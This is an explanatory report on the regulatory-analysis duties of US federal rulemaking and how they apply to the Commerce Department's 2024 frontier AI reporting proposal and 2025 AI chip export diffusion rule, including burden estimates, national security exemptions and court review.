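# Burden estimates and regulatory analysis in US federal rules on frontier AI reporting and AI chip exports

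## The economic and paperwork analyses required of US federal rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys the defence industry, proposed one rule on the largest artificial intelligence systems in September 2024 and issued another in January 2025. The 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required developers of the largest AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to the bureau every quarter. The 2025 diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), required a licence to export advanced AI chips, or the trained parameters of the most advanced models, anywhere in the world. BIS estimated 5,000 hours of paperwork a year for the proposal and about 800 extra filings for the diffusion rule, but it published no full cost-benefit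 analysis for either. Judging those estimates and the missing analyses requires knowing what analysis agencies must ordinarily do when they make a rule. Congress and successive presidents have added requirements over eighty years, and there are now half a dozen overlapping tests of a rule's cost, each applying under different conditions.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model on data. A computing cluster is a group of machines connected by a network fast enough for them to work together on one job. Model weights are the numbers a model has learned by the end of training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a foreign recipient. A licence exception is a standing permission to export without applying for a licence if the shipment meets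 stated conditions.

### Notice and comment

The oldest of these duties comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under section 553, an agency making a rule with the force of law publishes a proposal, accepts written comments from anyone, and then publishes the final text with an explanation, normally at least thirty days before it takes effect. A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or a serious comment.

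The Act does not explicitly require cost-benefit analysis, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) notes. However, a company that disputes the agency's cost estimates can submit its own figures in comments, and the agency must then address them.

An agency can also issue an interim final rule, which takes legal effect at once and is opened to comments afterward. To skip the proposal stage, the agency needs a ground such as "good cause" or an exemption from Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the diffusion rule this way. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May, the day comments closed, to comply with most of it.

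### Review by the White House

Dollar figures enter with the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), which President Clinton signed on 30 September 1993 and which still governs. Under it the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews other agencies' rules before they appear. Agencies must send OIRA every "significant regulatory action". In the 1993 wording, that means a rule that may do at least one of these things:

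1. affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or do material harm to the economy, to one sector of it, to productivity, competition, jobs, the environment, public health or safety, or to state, local or tribal governments;
2. clash seriously with what another agency is doing or planning;
3. materially change the budgetary effect of benefits, grants, user fees or loans;
4. raise new legal or policy issues.

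A rule of the first kind is called *economically significant*, or a "section 3(f)(1)" rule after the part of the order that defines it. For any significant rule, the agency sends OIRA the draft, a statement of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its potential costs and benefits, which can be short and entirely in words. For an economically significant rule, the agency must also quantify the costs and benefits as far as is feasible, do the same for reasonable alternatives, and make the resulting regulatory impact analysis public once the rule appears. A rule that is significant only because it raises a new policy issue can therefore complete White House review without a dollar estimate of its costs or benefits.

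OIRA makes the final decision on whether a rule is significant, according to the Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group. A rule that would materially harm one industry or its competitive position belongs in the costliest class whatever its annual dollar effect. OIRA counts benefits, costs and transfers (money that moves from one group to another) toward the annual figure, so in principle an exporter's lost sales count as much as its legal fees. The order gives nobody a right to sue, so a chip company that thinks OIRA put a rule in the wrong class cannot use the order to challenge that decision in court.

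Clinton's order also recommends at least 60 days for public comment in most cases. For the 2024 reporting proposal BIS allowed 30.

The dollar threshold has changed twice. It was $100 million, not adjusted for inflation, until April 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14094 raised it to $200 million and directed OIRA to adjust it every three years for changes in gross domestic product. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 along with dozens of others (Federal Register, 2025), including Executive Order 14110, the AI order that had directed Commerce to collect the reports. The threshold returned to $100 million, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Economically significant rules*, and OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) still gave that figure in July 2026. BIS issued both of its AI rules under the higher threshold, and published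 the diffusion rule five days before the revocation.

Trump otherwise kept Clinton's order and extended it to the independent agencies, which earlier presidents had left out. It is less clear how much analysis the order still produces. In *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues (2026) observe that the administration seems to rely less on impact analysis than on legal argument to justify its rules. They cite an October 2025 memorandum in which OIRA's acting head encouraged agencies to justify repeals on legal grounds. He also promised faster reviews, with a maximum of 28 days for a repeal supported by a factual record and 14 days for the repeal of a rule deemed unlawful on its face, compared with the usual maximum of 120 days.

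### Circular A-4

OMB explains how to do the analysis in a guidance document, Circular A-4. OMB (2003) developed it with the Council of Economic Advisers and put the draft through public comment and peer review. Analysts who follow it explain why the rule is needed, compare it with other ways of achieving the same goal, and set out the benefits and costs of each main option, in monetary terms where possible. The Congressional Research Service describes the finished analysis as one of several inputs to the decision, alongside what the statute requires and what the administration wants.

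OMB (2023) replaced the circular in November 2023, and two of the changes would matter a good deal to a security rule. The first cut the default discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future sums, from 3 to 2 percent, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The 2003 text had also called for a calculation at 7 percent. A benefit of $100 million ten years away is worth about $82 million today at 2 percent, $74 million at 3 and $51 million at 7, so the lower rate favours rules with distant benefits. The second change concerned whose gains and losses to count, which matters for an export rule because many of the losers are foreign buyers. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB now recommended a global point of view, whereas the 2003 circular had started from US residents and treated effects abroad separately.

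In Executive Order 14192 of 31 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), Trump directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version of the circular and restore the text of 17 September 2003. OMB did so on 12 February in memorandum M-25-15, and the White House's list of such memoranda shows no further change to the circular up to June 2026. The 2003 text is therefore in force now, although the 2023 text was in force when BIS issued both AI rules. The order also required agencies to name ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new one's costs, with an exception for national security functions.

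The benefit of preventing an adversary from building a weapon is hard to express in dollars. For such benefits, the 2003 circular offers a break-even calculation, in which the analyst works out how large the unpriced benefit would have to be to cover the known costs. If a rule costs $200 million a year and might prevent a $100 billion disaster, it breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Readers can then judge whether a reduction that large is believable.

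### Counting hours of paperwork

The Paperwork Reduction Act, which Congress passed in 1980 and rewrote in 1995, has a narrower aim, mainly to let OMB track and limit the total amount of information the government demands. It applies when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or firms, and OMB treats any reporting duty in a rule that applies generally as meeting that threshold. The agency estimates the burden, takes comments and sends the request to OIRA, which can approve it for up to three years and give it a control number. No one can be penalized for ignoring a federal information request that lacks a valid control number.

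An umbrella clearance, which OMB also calls a "generic" clearance, covers a family of surveys under a single control number. OIRA approves the general plan and a total number of hours, and the agency can send out individual surveys without a new full approval for each. BIS has an umbrella clearance, numbered 0694-0119, for its studies of the defence industry. In the 2024 reporting proposal, BIS planned to put the AI reports under this clearance without raising the approved total.

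The burden estimate itself is a multiplication:

burden hours per year = respondents × responses per respondent per year × hours per response

Suppose a rule requires 12 chip distributors to file a report every quarter, and each report takes 25 hours. The burden is 12 × 4 × 25 = 1,200 hours a year. If an hour of staff time costs $80 with benefits and overheads, the annual cost is $96,000. All of these factors are estimates, and the hours per response are usually the least certain, because the agency has to guess how long distributors will need to complete a form they have not yet seen. If lawyers and engineers need 100 hours for each report, the total rises to 4,800 hours and $384,000 a year.

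Even a perfect burden estimate would omit most of a trade rule's cost. Suppose the filing starts a government review that delays one distributor's $50 million order for three months. At 7 percent a year, the delay alone costs $875,000, about nine times the paperwork cost for all twelve firms. If the buyer gives up and orders from a foreign competitor, the distributor loses its whole profit on the sale. A manufacturer may also spend a year redesigning a chip to fall outside the rule. None of this counts as burden under the Act, which covers only the time and money people spend on supplying the information, such as the price of a record-keeping system.

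The burden estimate is a valid measure of paperwork. Lost sales and delay belong in the regulatory impact analysis, and when that analysis is missing, the burden estimate is the only quantity in the notice and is easy to misread as the cost of the rule. The two measures are also on very different scales. At $80 an hour, paperwork alone would reach the $100 million threshold only at 1.25 million hours a year. That is still a small amount for the government as a whole. The American Action Forum's *2025 The Year in Regulation* reports that the final rules of 2025 cut nearly 60 million hours annually.

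### Small firms, mandates and Congress

The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 protects small businesses, small non-profit bodies and small local governments. If a rule will have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of them, the agency must publish an initial analysis with the proposal and a final one with the finished rule. These analyses cover how many small entities the rule affects and what the agency did to limit the impact on them. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy monitors compliance, and courts can review parts of it. An agency can skip both analyses by certifying that no such impact will occur, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit and Other Analysis Requirements in the Rulemaking Process* explains, but it must give a factual basis. For the reporting proposal, Commerce defined a small business using ceilings of $47 million in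 yearly revenue and 1,500 employees, which the companies that train the largest models far exceed.

An agency can make this certification even when a rule imposes enormous costs, provided they fall on large companies. The Act also covers only rules that must go through notice and comment, so an agency that lawfully skips the proposal stage does not have to do this analysis either.

The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 applies regardless of firm size. It requires an agency to prepare a written assessment of costs and benefits when a rule may make state, local and tribal governments, or the private sector, spend more than $100 million in any one year, adjusted for inflation. This duty also applies only if the agency has published a proposal. Spending on new security equipment counts toward the threshold, but losses from losing a foreign customer do not. OMB collects the assessments. A court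 can order an agency to produce a missing assessment but cannot strike down the rule for lack of one.

Congress has the last check on a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each final rule, including interim final rules, to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, before it can take effect. OIRA decides whether the rule is "major", meaning that it is likely to have a yearly effect of $100 million or more, to raise costs or prices sharply, or to do significant harm to competition, innovation or the ability of American firms to compete with foreign ones. The last criterion is especially relevant to export controls. Because the $100 million threshold is set by statute, Biden's 2023 order did not change it. For the next 21 months, a rule with a yearly effect of $150 million could be major under the Act but fall below the White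 House's own dollar threshold. OMB has used a broader definition in its reports to Congress on the costs and benefits of regulation. The 2017 draft report counted a final rule as major if it met the Act's definition, reached the threshold for unfunded mandates or was economically significant (White House, 2017).

Under the Congressional Review Act, a major rule normally has to wait 60 days before it takes effect, and the Government Accountability Office reports to Congress within 15 days on whether the agency followed the required steps. The agency must submit any cost-benefit analysis it has done, but the Act doesn't require it to do one. Congress can then cancel the rule by a joint resolution, which needs the President's signature or a vote to override his veto. After that, the agency may not issue substantially the same rule again without new legislation. The power is most useful just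 after a change of president. In 2025 Congress and Trump used it to repeal a number of Biden-era rules, saving $4 billion by the American Action Forum's estimate.

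## National security exemptions from those analyses, 1946 to 2023

Most of these duties have an exception for national security. Congress and the White House wrote the exceptions at different times and with different limits, so a rule can be exempt from one duty but subject to another. BIS based its 2024 reporting proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It based the 2025 diffusion rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorizes Commerce's controls on civilian goods with military uses. Congress exempted rules under both statutes from much of the Administrative Procedure Act, but it still requires public comment on DPA rules, though not on most export rules.

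### The exception of 1946

Since 1946, the Administrative Procedure Act has exempted rules from section 553, its notice-and-comment section, "to the extent that there is involved" a "military or foreign affairs function of the United States". An agency can issue an exempt rule without a proposal, a comment period or a thirty-day wait before the rule takes effect. The exemption covers only section 553, so a person harmed by the rule can still ask a court to review it under a separate part of the Act.

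The scope of "foreign affairs function" is less clear. The congressional committees behind the 1946 Act meant the phrase to cover matters where public rulemaking would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences", not everything with a foreign element. Some courts still ask agencies to show something similar.

Agencies have tended to read the exception more broadly. The State Department, which controls weapons exports, has claimed since 1954 that its list of controlled weapons falls within it, according to the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). The judges thought Congress had accepted that view in 1976, when it kept the existing arms-export regulations in force, but they decided the case on other grounds.

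A national security exemption is harder to justify for a licensing rule on commercial chips than for a list of missiles, since most of the chip buyers are private companies. BIS did not have to make that argument for its AI rules, because Congress had already given it separate exemptions in the DPA and ECRA.

### The Defense Production Act, 1950 and 1992

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, in the third month of the Korean War. The act exempted everything done under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, except for the duty to publish information about an agency's rules and procedures. Officials had to attach to each regulation a statement that they had consulted industry representatives and considered their recommendations, or that special circumstances had made this impracticable. But a regulation would stand even if a court later found the statement false, so firms could not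 enforce their right to be consulted.

Congress rewrote the section in 1992. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, a DPA regulation "shall not be subject to sections 551 through 559 of title 5", which include the notice-and-comment section. The next paragraph restores most of notice and comment by requiring the agency to publish the regulation, allow at least 30 days for comments, consider all of them, and print written responses with the final text.

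An agency can waive the comment period at the outset only if it finds that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make it impracticable. Even then, the regulation must be temporary, the agency must publish its finding, and the public must get 30 days to comment before any regulation becomes final.

In practice, the rulemaking procedure under the Defense Production Act (DPA) is close to the ordinary one, and in one respect it is stricter. The 1946 exception for military functions is part of section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which no longer applies to DPA rules. The DPA's comment requirement covers "any regulation" except procurement rules, which have their own procedure. An agency therefore cannot skip comment on a DPA rule just by calling it a military function. Congress also did not exempt DPA rules from the Administrative Procedure Act's court-review sections, 701 to 706,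 so a company can still sue over a final rule on the ground that the agency ignored the company's evidence on costs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sought public comment on proposed rules before it turned to AI. In 2010 it proposed changes to the system by which the government can make companies fill defence orders ahead of civilian ones. It received one comment, according to its *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), and published a second proposal before finishing the rule. BIS allowed 30 days for comment on its 2024 reporting proposal, the statutory minimum.

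### Export controls, 1979 to 2018

The United States has had a comprehensive peacetime system of export controls since 1949, and Congress exempted it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) from the start. The Export Administration Act of 1979 continued to exempt the Commerce Department's export control work from the APA's rulemaking and court-review provisions. According to the National Academies, no other major export control statute of the time had such an exemption from court review.

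Congress softened the exemption with a statement of intent, which the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2002) reproduces. As far as practicable, Commerce was to issue all new export controls "in proposed form with meaningful opportunity for public comment before taking effect". If a control had to take effect immediately, Commerce was to take comments afterward and reissue the rule after considering them.

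The 1979 Act was temporary and lapsed more than once. During the lapses, presidents kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law has no comparable exemption from rulemaking procedure, and BIS usually cited the 1946 exception for military and foreign affairs functions instead.

ECRA gave export controls a permanent statute in 2018. Section 1762 (50 U.S.C. 4821) provides that Commerce's work under the statute "shall not be subject to" the Administrative Procedure Act's procedural sections (551 and 553 to 559) or its court-review sections (701 to 706), with exceptions for two enforcement provisions. The exempted procedures include notice and comment and the delay before a rule takes effect. Congress did not carry over the 1979 statement that Commerce should propose controls before imposing them. It required the president to notify one committee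 in each chamber before amending the export regulations and to explain the intent and rationale, but the text does not mention a cost estimate.

BIS's account of its own practice suggests that the lost 1979 statement had changed little, though it had given critics a text to cite. When a commenter urged BIS to return to its old practice of consulting before it regulated, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that it had never had such a general practice. It said it had published proposals during a reform that moved items from State's control to Commerce's, when the items were already controlled and the changes were not urgent. Before that reform, the vast majority of its rules had been issued as final or interim final rules from the outset. BIS added that imposing controls without a proposal was consistent with its authority under ECRA.

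### The White House order and the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act

President Clinton reused the 1946 phrase in Executive Order 12866. The order's definition of a "rule" excludes rules that pertain to "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", so OIRA does not review them. The exclusion does not cover procurement rules or those "involving the import or export of non-defense articles and services".

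In export law, "defense articles" are the items on State's munitions list. Advanced AI chips are on Commerce's separate list of civilian and dual-use goods, so a rule restricting their export goes to OIRA even if its purpose is entirely military. In January 2020, many ordinary firearms and computer files for 3D-printed guns moved from State's list to Commerce's, which brought future export rules for those items under the order and its White House review.

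The order does not depend on section 553 and covers final rules as well as proposals, so BIS must give OIRA a full analysis of any economically significant chip rule, even if it never published a proposal. ECRA alone does not explain why a chip rule lacks this analysis. Either OIRA did not classify the rule as economically significant, or BIS relied on an emergency clause, under which an agency follows the analytical steps only "to the extent practicable", or BIS did not comply.

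The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 does not apply to any provision of a proposed or final regulation that "is necessary for the national security" or for carrying out a treaty. The Act does not define "necessary", and in practice the agency issuing the rule decides whether the exclusion applies. A court cannot strike down a rule for lacking the assessment the Act requires, so an agency that applies the exclusion too broadly does not put its rule at risk.

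### How one exemption removes another

The Regulatory Flexibility Act, which protects small firms, has no general security exception. Export rules escape it through the following steps:

1. ECRA exempts an export rule from section 553, so BIS has no duty under that section to publish a proposal.
2. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires an analysis only when section 553 "or any other law" makes the agency publish a proposal. For most export controls, no other law does.
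3. BIS therefore owes neither the analysis nor a certification that the effect on small firms is minor.

The small-business duties do apply to rules issued under the DPA. The Regulatory Flexibility Act imposes them when the Administrative Procedure Act "or any other law" requires a published proposal, and the DPA's own rulemaking section requires one. BIS addressed these duties in its 2024 proposal. A chip distributor with 40 employees therefore has more procedural protection against a quarterly questionnaire than against an export ban that could close it down.

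The duty to assess unfunded mandates also does not apply to an interim final rule on exports, whether or not the rule is necessary for national security, because the agency published no proposal first.

The Paperwork Reduction Act still applies because it covers federal demands for information, whatever process the agency uses to make them. The Act is in title 44 of the US Code, and the exemptions in the DPA and ECRA do not cover that title. Its security exclusions are narrow and mainly concern intelligence and code-breaking work. If normal clearance would probably cause public harm, OMB can quickly approve a collection for up to 180 days, but the agency must still request that approval. A licence application is a demand for information, so the agency must account for the extra applications a chip rule will cause.

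BIS must also still send its export rules to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, because ECRA does not list that act's chapter of title 5 among its exemptions.

Agencies must estimate the paperwork burden of every chip rule, but whether they must estimate other costs depends on how OIRA classifies the rule. A burden estimate can therefore be the only cost estimate in a rule.

### ECRA's duty to consider the economy

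Congress meant BIS to consider costs. The first paragraph of ECRA's opening statement of policy (50 U.S.C. 4811) allows controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as national security or foreign policy requires. The quoted phrase comes from the 1979 Act.

In the third paragraph, Congress declared that national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, and that this leadership requires American firms to be competitive abroad. The effect of controls on leadership and competitiveness "must be evaluated on an ongoing basis and applied in imposing ...". Elsewhere in the policy, Congress warned that controls the United States imposes alone are less effective when foreign suppliers sell the same goods. The last paragraph allows the government to use its powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the preceding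 ten paragraphs.

Together, these provisions require BIS to evaluate much of what a regulatory impact analysis covers, including lost sales, the response of foreign competitors, and the long-run effect on research. But Congress did not specify a method, require figures, or require BIS to publish its evaluation with each rule. A company that thinks BIS skipped the evaluation would have difficulty finding someone who can make the agency comply.

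The courts provide little check on these exemptions. In the Washington case, 22 states and the District of Columbia challenged the transfer of the 3D-printed-gun files. Commerce had taken comments on a proposal that left its existing export rules unchanged, then added a provision on files posted online to the final text. A district judge issued an injunction, faulting Commerce for giving the public no chance to comment on the addition, but the Ninth Circuit threw it out. The majority reasoned that people can sue the federal government only with its consent, and that Congress gave that consent for challenges to agencies in section 702 of the Administrative Procedure Act. Because ECRA excludes section 702, Commerce's actions under ECRA are "in effect, judicially unreviewable". One judge dissented, objecting that the new system would escape proper oversight.

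In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that ECRA does not rule out every lawsuit. A company can still bring an *ultra vires* claim, which argues that the agency acted beyond its legal powers. It must show that the agency broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory"; ordinary mistakes of law or fact are not enough. FedEx, which had paid penalties of $370,000 and $500,000 over shipments that lacked the necessary licences, lost its challenge to Commerce's view that a carrier can be liable without knowing of the violation.

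The D.C. Circuit applied that test again eleven days later in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on the Entity List for using forced labour. Foreign parties on that list generally cannot receive American exports without a licence. The mill argued that ECRA's listing provision covered weapons, terrorism and similar threats but did not mention human rights. The judges cited a general power to take "any other action" necessary to carry out the Act, and the deference courts owe the executive on foreign affairs. They also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever support such a claim.

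A chipmaker would probably not win by arguing that BIS never gave "full consideration" to the economy. The word "only" makes the phrase look like a condition, so a rule might fail if BIS admitted in the preamble that nobody had considered the economy at all, but an agency is unlikely to admit that. If BIS wrote even a paragraph on competitiveness, a judge would have to find the paragraph inadequate, and ECRA keeps courts from making that kind of judgment by excluding the Administrative Procedure Act. The final paragraph of the policy is not much more useful to the chipmaker. In the Esquel case, the judges upheld the listing as a way to protect human rights, one of the statute's many purposes, and did not ask whether it advanced all the others.

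This leaves enforcement to OIRA and Congress. OIRA can send a draft back for more analysis, but it answers to the same president as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Congress receives advance notice of amendments and an annual report that must describe how the year's controls affected American scientific and technological leadership. A commenter told BIS that it needed formal input from industry to make the report accurate, and BIS said it intended to ask for public comments in the next annual cycle. But the report covers all the year's controls together and comes after they have taken effect.

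### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022, as an interim final rule that also covered supercomputers and chip-making equipment. The controls took effect in stages that month. BIS later extended the comment deadline to 31 January 2023 to give firms more time to study the rule.

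The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 comments on 78 topics in response to its first interim final rule, and answered those on chips in a second interim final rule in October 2023. Most of the second rule took effect on 17 November, a month before its comment period closed.

Rules issued under ECRA, including these two, end their preambles with nearly identical statements. BIS cites section 1762 as exempting the rule from the requirements for notice, comment and a delayed effective date. It then reasons that the Regulatory Flexibility Act does not apply because no law requires a proposed rule, so it has prepared no analysis. For the Paperwork Reduction Act, it lists the information collections that the rule affects and estimates the change in submissions, mainly licence applications.

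A count of submissions leaves out firms that do a lot of work to establish that they have nothing to submit. If 500 firms each spent 200 hours checking their products and found that none needed a licence, they would have spent 100,000 hours, but the estimate of additional applications would still be zero. One commenter on the 2022 rule estimated that it affected tens of millions of components, software and other items, each needing marking, analysis or other handling. Another expected smaller firms to stop legal exports because they could not tell what the rule covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed that only a handful of experts could follow the rule, but it simplified the text and said this should reduce compliance costs where possible.

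Several commenters quoted ECRA's economic policy to BIS, and one said that a proper economic analysis would need information from industry. BIS agreed that such input was important. It said that it had taken a "calibrated approach" in the 2022 rule to avoid undercutting American technology leadership or interfering unduly with trade. It acknowledged that Chinese suppliers might fill the gap left by American suppliers and promised to monitor this. It also said that it took concerns about the wider consequences into account, but that they could not deter it from protecting national security.

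Outsiders also struggle to check the application estimates against what happened. A commenter asked BIS to include pending cases, planned denials and applications returned without action in any licensing data it released. BIS answered that a statute generally bars it from disclosing such information unless release is in the national interest, with a limited exception for congressional committees.

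### The arguments for and against the exemptions

The best argument for issuing export controls without advance notice is that buyers would learn from a proposal what to buy before the rule took effect. In 2023, responding to a request for longer lead times, BIS said that if the 2022 rule had taken effect six months later, Chinese companies could have used the time to acquire key chip-making tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Chip-making tools stay useful for years, so a rush of orders before a control began could defeat much of its purpose.

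BIS can sometimes also stop such a rush by telling a company in a letter that specific products now need a licence. In August 2022, six weeks before the rule, the government told Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips needed a licence for China, effective immediately. Letters are practical when one or two companies make the product, but they would have been far less practical for the whole range of tools and components in the 2022 rule.

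The risk that buyers will stockpile before a rule takes effect is a reason to withhold advance notice, but a weak reason to withhold analysis, because a cost estimate published on the day the rule takes effect gives buyers no extra time. BIS could also publish an estimate afterward, and it had a year to do so between the two chip rules. The risk of stockpiling does not explain why a court should not review the rule once it is in force.

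Secrecy is a better reason for limiting what an analysis contains. To value the benefits of a chip control, officials would have to say how soon they expect an adversary to build a particular weapon without the chips, and the answer might reveal what US intelligence agencies know. The costs are less sensitive because they are largely lost sales and compliance work at American companies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already lets companies mark confidential business information in their comments. BIS's *Part 756* also sets out procedures for protecting classified material when a case does reach court.

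The 2022 rule also shows what can go wrong without prior comment. BIS consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, before issuing the rule. But the rule measured chips in trillions of "operations" per second without defining an operation, and BIS later agreed that the measure was ambiguous and replaced it. A commenter also found that the rule had accidentally put a licence requirement on certain computer technology for every country except Canada. BIS confirmed the mistake and corrected the text about thirteen months after the rule first took effect. The firms that found these problems could probably have found them in a proposed rule, but publishing a proposal first would have caused the delay that BIS wanted to avoid.

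Criticism of the blanket exemption predates all chip controls. In a 1972 study, the law professor Arthur Bonfield argued that the military and foreign affairs exception was far broader than its reasons required. The following year, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, urged Congress in Recommendation 73-5 to abolish the exception and exempt only matters that an executive order requires to be kept secret. Under this proposal, agencies that needed to act quickly could still skip public comment for "good cause", but they would have to explain why in each case. Congress kept the exception, and in the 1979 Act it renewed the wider exemption for export controls.

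More recent criticism has focused on the Entity List. Moloney (2025) argues that listings often lack transparency, take a long time to undo and receive little court review. Moloney wants the government to give listed companies factual reasons and cite the specific provisions of ECRA behind each decision, and argues that this would safeguard BIS's authority. The proposal concerns individual listings but would also suit general rules. BIS could name the part of section 4811 that a control serves and state the control's expected cost without giving buyers advance warning.

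The Conference's approach would probably have left the October 2022 rule in place, because BIS had a plausible case for urgency. It would have had more effect on slower rules, because an agency that had spent months drafting would have had to explain why it could not also have asked for comments. Companies could then have put their own figures on the record before the rule took effect, though this would not have guaranteed a cost-benefit analysis.

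### Which duties apply under each statute

| Duty | Rule under the DPA | Export rule on chips under ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a proposal and take comments | Yes, for at least 30 days; waiver only for urgent, temporary rules | Generally no, though BIS may choose to |
| Answer comments in writing | Yes | No |
| Review by OIRA if the rule is significant | Yes, unless the rule pertains to a military or foreign affairs function | Yes, because chips are non-defence goods |
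| Full regulatory impact analysis | Only if OIRA reviews the rule and it is economically significant | Only if the rule is economically significant |
| Small-business analysis or certification | Yes | No, unless another law requires a proposal |
| Unfunded mandates assessment | Not if the rule is "necessary for the national security"; otherwise above the cost threshold | Not for an interim final rule; the security exclusion may also apply |
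| Estimate of paperwork burden | Yes, if the rule demands information from ten or more people or firms | Yes, on the same condition |
| Submission to Congress before taking effect | Yes, for final and interim final rules | Yes, for final and interim final rules |
| Consideration of effects on the US economy | No general duty in the rulemaking section | Yes, under section 4811, with no set method or duty to publish |
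| Court review | Yes, under the Administrative Procedure Act | Only for a plain breach of a clear statutory limit, in the D.C. Circuit's view; in effect none, in the Ninth Circuit's |

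## The 2024 proposal to make AI developers report, and its estimate of 5,000 hours

The 2024 reporting proposal began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to collect information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It also required Commerce to collect information from any company or person who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster.

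Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters, learned from broad data (generally without human labels) and worked in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The definition still covered a model if its developer had added safeguards against those uses.

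Developers had to describe their training plans and how they protected the work from attack. They had to state who owned and held the model weights and how they protected the weights. Developers also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm, and their response to those results. Cluster owners had to report only each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

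A developer often can't tell before training whether a model will be dangerous. Section 4.2 therefore also directed Commerce to set technical conditions, mainly amounts of computing power, that would determine in practice who had to report. Commerce was to update these conditions as the technology advanced.

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said at a Stanford event that the administration was preparing to use the DPA this way, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). BIS later called it a "pilot survey" in its press statement on the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and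 Compute Providers* (2024). Neither the statement nor the proposal gives the number of companies surveyed.

The missing count matters because the pilot was the best available evidence of how long AI companies need to answer these questions. BIS could have asked each respondent how many hours it spent and multiplied to estimate the total. It may have done so, but the proposal doesn't include those figures.

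### Who would have had to report, and when

BIS published the proposal on 11 September 2024. The duties in the Federal Register text applied to any "covered U.S. person", which meant American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Universities and non-profit laboratories were not exempt. The procedure ran as follows:

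1. A company checks whether it is doing either of two things, or plans to within six months. One is a training run of more than 10^26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros). The other is acquiring, building or coming into possession of a cluster that can perform more than 10^20 operations a second, on a network faster than 300 gigabits a second.
2. If so, it emails BIS by the next quarterly date (15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October) and lists what it plans for the following six months. A notice due on 15 April covers plans up to 15 October.
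3. BIS sends questions, and the company answers all of them within 30 calendar days.
4. If BIS finds a filing incomplete, the company has 14 days to send a corrected version. This repeats until BIS is satisfied.
5. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days, though it can ask for more.
6. Once the company has nothing left to report, it confirms this by email in each of the next seven quarters and can then stop.

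These deadlines could fill most of a quarter. Suppose a company sends its notice on 15 April and receives the questions on 1 May. Its answers are due on 31 May. If BIS finds a gap on 10 June, the correction is due on 24 June. If BIS then asks for clarification on 1 July, the company must answer by 8 July, a week before its next notice is due.

Both thresholds were very high for 2024. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a cluster would have needed around 100,000 of them to reach the cluster threshold. Running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, that cluster would complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so the two thresholds would tend to apply to the same companies.

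The cluster threshold was inexact because BIS did not specify the precision of the arithmetic. The H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so a company with 60,000 of the chips could be above or below the threshold, depending on which was used. BIS did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and it excluded gains from "sparsity", a technique that raises a chip's rated speed by skipping zeros. It had also changed the interim test in Biden's order, which used a network speed of 100 gigabits a second and covered only machines in a single data centre.

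The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. BIS said it would cover those models in a separate survey, so the 5,000-hour estimate presumably excludes them.

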